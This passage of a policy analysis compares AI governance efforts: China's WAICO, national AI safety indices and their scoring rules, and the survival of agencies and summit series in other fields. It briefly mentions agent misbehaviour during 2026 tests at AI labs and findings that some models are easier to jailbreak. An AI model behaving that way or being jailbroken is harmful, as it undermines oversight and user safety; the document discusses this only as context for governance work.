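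Blablová sees WAICO mainly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she doubts that rule-making is the best starting point for understanding it. Xi has promised training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and a weather warning system that uses AI. Guo said on 9 November that the organisation's focus is practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Yicai, 2026).

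The evidence fits Blablová's reading better. In Seoul, Britain and its partners tried to define dangerous capabilities, but they then let the work lapse, and WAICO has not picked it up. China is responding to a different need. Many governments want AI they can afford and a say in how others govern it, as the New Delhi summit had also made obvious. A country that meets this need may win lasting support, but it would be leading on access more than on severe risks.

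China also has a commercial interest in this. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that Beijing wants Chinese open models to become the global default. Poorer countries are an obvious market because they care more about cost than about small gains on benchmarks. Her main doubt is whether companies that give their models away can earn enough to keep competing. If they cannot, China would have less to offer WAICO's members.

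China still seems to be taking up loss of control, but elsewhere. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits and for communicating when something goes wrong, SBS reported. In November China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Washington has shown no sign of accepting.

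Like Britain's arrangement at Bletchley, this one has a broad forum for many countries and a smaller one for work on dangerous models. Most WAICO members would take no part in the Chinese-American talks, despite Beijing's message about equal rights. Limiting the talks to two governments is practical, because two can agree on emergency contacts faster than 38 can. But the countries that adopt Chinese models would have little influence over how anyone deals with those models' worst risks.

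Less than five months after the signing, it is too early to judge how much the membership matters. Signatures show interest, as they did in New Delhi, but joining WAICO is a greater commitment than joining a summit, because members that ratify will owe money every year and must give at least a year's notice before leaving. If most of the 38 ratify and pay, China will have a permanent organisation that, unlike the AI summits, does not need a new host each year.

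Even then, WAICO would need to do some safety work before it counted as a successor to Bletchley. A joint test of the Chinese open models its members are likely to use would be a good start, but China would have to let members publish the results. Blablová noted that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so members would have a direct interest in such a test.

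## Assessments that compare countries

Britain's bid for leadership rests mostly on testing and China's mostly on access to AI, so it is hard to compare them directly. Several organisations have tried to compare national policies on common measures. The most detailed comparison on frontier AI is the November 2026 report that Zeng Yi co-led for the World Internet Conference. It is the first edition, so it cannot show whether any country's lead has lasted. But its rating rules are all published, so readers can work out which kinds of decline would lower a country's rating.

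### How a country gets its rating

The report covers 24 countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. It rates each of them on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The ratings depend on 130 yes-or-no questions, which researchers answered using public evidence such as laws, official announcements and membership lists. To count, laws and institutions had to exist on 31 August 2026. Actions such as fines, emergency exercises and published reports had to fall between 1 January 2024 and that date.

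Each country gets one of five tiers on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The assessment treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the rules for indicator 2.1, on safety research.

| Tier | What a country needs for safety research |
|---|---|
| S | A national research body or programme, dedicated government funding, an official method for assessing AI risks, and an official safety report since January 2024 |
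| A | A national body and an official report, plus either the funding or the method |
| B | Any one of the national body, the official method or the official report |
| C | Safety research by domestic institutions, or a part in international research or joint tests |
| D | Does not meet the conditions for C |

Britain should get at least an A because it has a national institute, dedicated funding and the Frontier AI Trends Report. It would get an S if the researchers also accepted one of its publications as an official method. Japan probably gets at least an A too, although its institute is much smaller, because budget and team size don't affect the grade.

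The rules can also produce odd results. A country with a well-funded institute and an official method but no recent report gets a B, and so does a country with one published report and no institute. Eleven of the 24 countries reached S or A on this indicator.

The researchers chart the countries' tiers, sorted by income group and then alphabetically, without adding them up. They reject any reading of the results as "a judgment or ranking" of a country's capacity. This is sensible because governments differ in how much they publish, and a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence. For example, the American centre does some of its testing in classified settings, so that testing could not count.

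Avoiding a ranking also protects the report from suspicion, because one with China near the top would have looked self-serving. China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote speech at the conference's summit that month (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*).

### Many rules, few ways to check them

The percentages below are shares of ratings, not of countries. For example, Institutions and organisation has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, of which 51 per cent were S or A.

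| Dimension | Ratings of S or A | Most common strength | Least common strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources for governance and oversight of the state's own AI use (7) |
| Risk monitoring and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and detecting anomalies (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
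| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Permissions and responsibility for AI agents (about a third of countries) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Most of these countries can write standards and join international bodies, but far fewer have good arrangements for restricting an AI system already in use or finding out quickly when one goes wrong. The gap in incident reporting is the most worrying, given what AI agents did during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in 2026.

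The scoring rules partly explain some of the low figures. A country can get an A on deployment controls only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. This helps to distinguish working powers from those that exist only on paper, but it also means that a government with strong powers and no occasion to use them gets a B at best.

Richer countries did better overall. The sample includes 13 high-income countries but only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, too few to generalize about poorer countries.

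### How a country can decline and keep its rating

The American testing centre stopped publishing, but this should not have lowered the United States' score on safety research. The centre still existed and had funding in August, and its earlier reports fell within the period assessed.

The effect of the halt depends on the period chosen for the next edition. If the period still starts in January 2024, the old reports will keep counting, however long the centre goes without publishing. If it starts later and no other federal body publishes a safety report, the United States would fall straight to B.

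The ratings would also not reflect a loss of access like Britain's with Mythos 5.1, because none of the 22 indicators covers whether foreign developers supply their models before release. A country gets an A for adversarial testing if its institutions have published tests of AI agents and attacks on specific models. Those can be models that anyone can download, so Britain could lose all its early access and still get an A.

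The rules on international participation have similar problems. The United States can count its membership of the network of institutes and its part in the joint test of November 2024, though it missed the latest test. Britain gets no credit for hosting the Bletchley summit, which took place two months too early. It would have to rely on having co-hosted the Seoul summit.

The ratings are a better measure of legal footing. The researchers did not treat adopting a rule as evidence that anyone had carried it out. To be rated S on laws and policies, a country needs binding duties and an official decision about a specific AI product. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, explains that a binding provision may achieve little without later guidance and an institution with enough authority to apply it. But it also assesses each jurisdiction's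 policies at a single date and does not show that any of them made people safer.

### When China overtook the United States

Zeng also leads the AGILE Index, whose two editions allow a comparison over time. The first, in February 2024, covered 14 countries. The second, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covered 40. Among the original 14, China and the United States swapped places, putting China first and the United States second. Singapore and Canada also moved a good deal, while Brazil and South Africa stayed near the bottom.

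Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, and give the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI as an example. The repeal was a real change in policy, but their scoring guide still uses the United States as an example of a country that gets full marks for comprehensive AI law. The two passages are hard to reconcile, so readers cannot easily check how much the repeal contributed to the fall.

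The method also changed between editions. The number of indicators rose from 39 to 43, and the researchers adopted a new way of estimating missing data. The larger sample matters too, because most of the scores measure how far a country is from the average:

score = 25 × (country's result − average) ÷ spread + 50

Suppose a country has a result of 50, the average is 40 and the spread is 10. Its score is 75. If new countries then bring the average down to 35 and widen the spread to 20, the same result scores about 69. The original countries stay in the same order on that measure, but fewer points separate them, so the measure has less effect on their overall places. Comparing only the original 14 countries does not remove this problem.

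Even a reliable change in the rankings would not show that China had taken the lead on AI safety, because a quarter of the total score is for AI development, including patents, data centres and private investment. Other parts cover public trust in AI and the share of women among researchers. The indicator for governance bodies records only whether a country has established or designated one, so a cut in staff or a halt to publication would not affect it. Chinese national and Beijing city funds paid for the research, which is relevant when the index ranks China first but does not prove bias.

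### One safety index and its readers

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), an offshoot of AGILE, is more relevant to frontier risk. It gave 40 countries scores out of 100 in February 2025. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. There seems to have been only one edition, so it cannot show whether Britain has kept second place.

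The index's list of national safety institutions includes bodies as different as AISI and Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the Argentine government announced among new tools against cybercrime. The list shows that governments are setting up bodies with "AI" and "safety" or "security" in their names, but it is poor evidence that these bodies can test a frontier model.

The score for international participation counts how many of ten past activities a country has joined, so it cannot fall when a country withdraws. Britain had joined nine and the United States all ten. American absence from later joint tests would not lower the US score.

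The researchers found no government strategy for planning against existential risk in any of the 40 countries. The remaining 40 per cent of that part of the score comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave to companies. Britain received Google DeepMind's D, so part of its score depends on a company that its government does not run.

Zeng wrote in the introduction that the index did not seek to divide countries into "paragons or laggards", but a chart of scores in descending order makes it easy to do so. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* also wrongly reported that the kingdom contributed 8.3 per cent of the world's AI safety research. In the index, that figure is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that concern safety. Its 217 papers are less than 1 per cent of the total for the 40 countries.

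### Why the rankings disagree

Other organisations reach different results because they measure different things. The Center for AI and Digital Policy judges countries by democratic values, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain highest among 80 countries. The Netherlands was only twelfth in that year's safety index. In July 2026 an index from Fudan University put the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, so a country with strong AI companies has an advantage whatever its safety policy.

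Britain does well in both the safety index and the democratic values index, which is decent evidence that its high position in early 2025 did not depend on one method. Neither index can show whether Britain kept that position through the disputes over access in 2026.

The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2025), from the research company Oxford Insights, has had eight editions, but change over time may still be hard to see because the company rewrote the index's central question for the latest one. The index also measures how ready governments are to use AI, and a government can be good at using AI without being able to test it.

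The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers more topics, including human rights and the role of civil society. It gives countries credit for what they set up, but also deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index does not directly assess whether policies work.

The average number of topics in national frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North between the assessment's two editions, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. In the Global South, 78 per cent of the cases were non-binding. Counts like these tend to rise over time because governments publish new frameworks more often than they withdraw old ones.

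Some measures also stop being useful for comparing countries once almost all of them meet the standard. All 40 countries in the second AGILE Index had a national AI strategy and had joined some form of international AI governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 16 of its 20 jurisdictions belonged to the Friends Group of Japan's Hiroshima process. That is a success for Japan, but membership is now of little use in judging which of those governments does the most.

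Company ratings can fall when researchers judge recent conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), four of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition did worse and one did better. xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F.

The World Internet Conference plans to publish its report every year, so the report could soon offer a similar comparison for governments. It would need to keep the same countries and rules each year, and count only reports and tests from the past year. It would be much better at detecting decline if it also included how many staff each institute has and how many models each received before release, though governments would have to be willing to disclose these figures.

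## How long government agencies and summit series last in other fields

The oldest AI safety institutes are only three years old, but political scientists have followed hundreds of government agencies and international organisations over decades. Their studies give a rough idea of how long such bodies last and what usually ends them, though the answers depend a good deal on what researchers count as an ending.

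### Are government agencies immortal?

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common belief that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the units inside the American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. According to Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, only 27 of the 421 organisations had ended. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put the death rate at 15 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because the 421 seem to include agencies founded after 1923, while the 15 per cent covers only those that already existed then. The 15 per cent figure is the better guide to survival, since an agency founded in 1970 had hardly had time to close by 1973.

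Lewis came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He listed the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the official government manual, which has an appendix of abolished bodies. Of the 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. Lewis gave this as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

The disagreement comes largely from the samples. Kaufman looked at two dates fifty years apart, so he missed every agency that opened after the first and closed before the second. Counting them would have raised his death rate. He also left out independent agencies, which may be more fragile than units inside a department. Boin and colleagues point out that Kaufman himself admitted his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

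Lewis followed agencies from their founding, so his figures are more relevant to a new body. They still fit a safety institute imperfectly, because he excluded research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual.

He also had to decide what counted as the end of an agency. He did not count a new name alone, or a move of the whole agency into a larger one. He did count a change of name, location and functions together, even if the staff stayed. A terminated agency's work usually continues somewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

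AISI might already count as terminated if this rule were applied mechanically. Since 2025 it has changed its name, moved to another part of government, and lost some tasks while gaining others. But the government moved it whole and most of its work continued, so it fits Lewis's exceptions better. Anyone who compiles a similar list in twenty years could easily misclassify it.

### What a change of government does

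Lewis wanted to know what ends agencies, so he estimated their hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an agency closes at a given age if it has lasted that long. In his model, each circumstance multiplies a baseline risk that all agencies share:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a circumstance, such as whether the president is "unfriendly", meaning from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was founded. Each b measures how much that circumstance affects the risk. The b for an unfriendly president is 0.52, and e^0.52 is about 1.7, so the risk is about 70 per cent higher. The table converts several of Lewis's estimates in the same way.

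| Circumstance | Estimate (b) | Risk compared with an otherwise similar agency |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the founding | 0.52 | 1.7 times |
| One party holds the White House and Congress | 0.67 | 2 times |
| House majority from a different party than at the founding | 0.26 | 1.3 times, but the evidence is weak |
| Congress created the agency by law | −0.73 | Half |
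| Founders meant the agency to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 times |

The risk to an agency is highest when one party controls the White House and Congress, and the other party controlled both when the agency was founded. Lewis estimated that this more than triples the risk. Elections can also threaten bodies that give technical advice. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies, had existed for 23 years when a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. The office had a basis in statute, which lowers the risk but does not remove it.

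The American testing centre survived under new names, although it had no statute and in 2025 faced an unfriendly president and a unified government. The danger from unified government will end in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

Agencies can be closed by the party that founded them as well as by its opponents. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's Democratic government created between 1933 and 1936, during the Great Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007. A Democratic president and a Democratic Congress had closed 83 per cent of the others. An emergency body can lose its purpose, or its founders can merge it into another organisation.

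Nineteen of the 63 lasted five years or less, so an institute that has lasted three years is still in the dangerous early period, even if it has survived an election.

The organisations that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 years for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted less than nine years. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern agrees with Lewis's larger sample. Boin and colleagues also found that the effect of an agency's original design changes as the agency ages, and concluded that the ability to adapt matters as much as clever design.

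Between 1989 and 2012, British executive agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly ones that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that relied less on government budgets were somewhat safer. These findings suggest AISI is vulnerable, since it is government-funded and gets a lot of press attention. Good scientific work may win it allies, but probably won't stop a later minister from replacing it with a new institute.

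### International organisations that stop working without closing

An organisation can also keep its offices and hold meetings after it has stopped achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) called such bodies zombies and measured how common they were among 70 international economic organisations.

Gray needed a test of output that would work for all of them. The organisations all aimed at freer trade, so she used a standard economic formula to predict how much their members should trade with each other, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. She then sorted each organisation, year by year:

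- alive, if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted
- a zombie, if it still met but its members traded less than predicted
- dead, if the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive

About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. The test is rather harsh on the staff, who cannot force companies to trade. It can also miss useful work unrelated to trade. ECOWAS, a West African organisation founded to promote trade, did little to promote it but later built what many people consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

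Gray found more zombie organisations where staff had little power to act independently and where the headquarters was in a place that qualified people avoid. She judged locations by the extra pay American diplomats receive for working in difficult cities, which is an indirect but plausible measure of staff quality. CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation, had trouble filling senior posts at its headquarters in Guyana as crime there rose. Renaming organisations did not help much. Central American governments gave their economic organisation three names while barely changing its membership or purpose.

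Stagnant organisations sometimes recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and met in full again in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Gray (2026) took a more favourable view of stagnant organisations in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. She argued that continued meetings can preserve legal authority, contacts and institutional memory until politics improves. She also recommended comparing an organisation with its own past. By that standard, the network of safety institutes could be stagnating or changing its role, since it has slowed its joint tests but started to write guidance. Another year without a joint test would make stagnation a more likely explanation.

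Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What kills international organisations?* reports that of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a data set with a similar share, 200 out of 534. Those that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 had ended within their first decade.

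The 39 per cent is much higher than the 10 per cent that Gray counted as dead, but the figures measure different things. Gray's shares seem to describe the condition of economic organisations in a typical year, whereas the 39 per cent is the proportion that had died by the end of the period. In nearly half of those deaths, a successor or another organisation took over. Another 48 organisations fell into disuse without anyone dissolving them.

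Organisations with many members, a worldwide reach and several functions were more likely to survive, perhaps because trouble in one region or subject did less damage. China's new AI organisation has some of these features, with 38 signatories and a broad list of tasks. The network of institutes is much smaller, but it does technical work, which is also associated with survival. Neither comparison is exact, because the Chinese organisation has barely started and the network has no founding treaty of the kind these studies require.

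An international organisation can survive the loss of a powerful member. Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals make an organisation end sooner, but that the departure of a region's leading power can prompt reform. The American absence from the latest joint test is therefore a bad sign for the network, but it does not prove that the network will fail.

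### Britain's earlier summit series, on cyberspace

The AI summits have no treaty or secretariat, so other summit series are a better comparison for them. The Global Conference on Cyberspace looks very similar. In 2011 Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, proposed an international meeting on "rules of the road" for cyberspace, according to IDSA's *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*. London hosted the first conference that year, followed by Budapest in 2012, Seoul in 2013, The Hague in 2015 and New Delhi in 2017.

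People doubted early on that the series was making progress. The Budapest conference attracted nearly 20 heads of state and ministers and 700 experts from 60 countries, but CircleID's *The London Process Arrived in Budapest* describes the series' direction as less clear afterwards and raises the possibility that it had become a travelling talking shop.

The subject also shifted with each host. The London conference discussed principles for behaviour in cyberspace. Seoul's stressed universal access as a way to speed up development, The Hague's stressed help for countries with less expertise, and New Delhi's stressed an inclusive cyberspace for sustainable development (CIRSD 2020). The AI summits shifted similarly, from a British concern with danger to an Indian concern with access. Two series are a small sample, but the resemblance suggests that Britain should have expected the shift when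 it gave the AI summits, which had no permanent staff, to other hosts.

Mexico was supposed to hold the fifth cyberspace conference but could not. IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, described the series as "moribund" until India stepped in. The hosts counted close to 4,000 delegates from 124 countries (Kamel 2017, *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*). India wanted a Delhi Declaration on behalf of everyone present but settled for a less contentious chair's statement, according to Global Partners Digital (2017), a group that works on human rights online.

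Digital Watch's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017) records that people who had followed the conference met three weeks later to discuss its possible future. No sixth conference seems to have taken place. The series could end without anyone cancelling it, because each conference needed a government willing to organise it and the series had no office of its own to find one.

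High attendance therefore did not reliably predict whether the conferences would continue. The AI summits are less likely to end soon, because the next two already have hosts.

The cyberspace conferences left behind a useful body, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which governments and their partners launched at The Hague in 2015 to help countries improve their cybersecurity. The forum outlasted the conferences and presented a plan for 2025 to 2027 in December 2025, according to the news listed beside GFCE's *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017*. Training officials is more modest than writing rules for state behaviour, but it gives people a reason to keep working between summits. Global Partners Digital noted that the Dutch hosts had welcomed every interested non-governmental group to the conference but had not involved them in launching the forum.

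### Four nuclear summits and a planned ending

President Barack Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010 to help keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, and chose to end the series there. It was a sensible time to stop, because Obama was about to leave office and Russia had stayed away from the 2016 summit.

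The leaders left action plans for five existing bodies or partnerships, including the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol. A contact group of officials kept in touch about the promises. A stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material, agreed in 2005, came into force a few weeks after the final summit. The summits had put pressure on governments to ratify it, though some would probably have done so anyway.

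Leaders at the nuclear security summits were expected to bring specific pledges and report on them at the next meeting. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and had removed it all by the Seoul summit two years later. Whether countries keep such pledges is a much better test of a summit than the number of signatures, because it is easy to check whether uranium has left a country. Governments at the AI summits never adopted a comparable practice. A pledge to give a national institute legal powers by the next meeting, for example, would have been just as easy to check.

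The nuclear summits mostly left out military stocks, which made up the bulk of the world's weapons-usable material, and they relied heavily on President Obama's interest. But Obama and the other leaders planned for that interest to end, while the founders of the AI summits made no plan for continuing work that a later host dropped.

### Military AI and the price of a clearer text

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate summit series on responsible military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley.

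| Summit | Countries that endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of the three texts is binding. The first was a modest call to action, but by the third summit the text had become more concrete on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, chains of command, risk assessment and testing, which made some governments uncomfortable. Relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened, so the wording cannot explain the whole drop.

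In the same month as the A Coruña summit, 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration. That was more than at earlier AI summits, but the text did not mention safety or risk, the series' original subject. The military summits kept to their subject but lost signatures, with 35 countries signing at A Coruña. For anyone who wants governments to limit a dangerous technology, 35 signatures on a clear text may be worth more than 90 on a vague one, though they would be worth a lot more if they included the countries with the most advanced military AI.

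The military series has also put its subject on the agenda of the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, in December 2024. Diplomats can continue the work there if the summits end, although the UN works slowly and the same major powers can resist there too.

### Where AI is different

AI summits and institutes seem to depend on interested hosts and ministers much as those in other fields do. They also seem to benefit from giving work to a permanent body, as happened with the cyber forum, the nuclear action plans and the OECD's reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code. But AI differs from the other fields in two ways that make survival a weaker sign of success.

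One difference is that AI changes faster than the problems these other bodies dealt with. Highly enriched uranium was the same material in 2016 as in 2010, so a good lock or a trained guard remained useful throughout the nuclear summits. AI models change so fast that tests for them soon become obsolete, as AISI found with its hardest cyber test. The Arab Maghreb Union could resume meetings after eighteen years because its members still had the same borders and largely the same trade problems. A safety institute that was inactive for even two years would probably return with outdated tests and without many of its specialists.

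The speed of AI development also makes the usual ways of counting survival too generous. Lewis would have counted an institute as surviving as long as it kept its name or its functions, even if it tested only old models. Gray's approach is better suited, because she asked what an organisation produced as well as whether it met. The equivalent for a safety institute would be how many of the newest models it had tested before release.

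The other difference is ownership: Ukraine's government could promise to remove its uranium because it controlled it, but Britain's government cannot promise that AISI will test Anthropic's next model, because Anthropic owns the model and the American government may have a say. Companies also own much of the internet, but the London conference was mainly about how people and governments should behave online, and the cyber forum could train officials without access to any company's unreleased products.

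The agency studies mostly cover what politicians do to a public body. A safety institute also depends on the cooperation of companies, which can end without any change in its budget, staff or legal status. AISI kept its funding through the 2024 election, but two years later it did not get access to Mythos 5.1.
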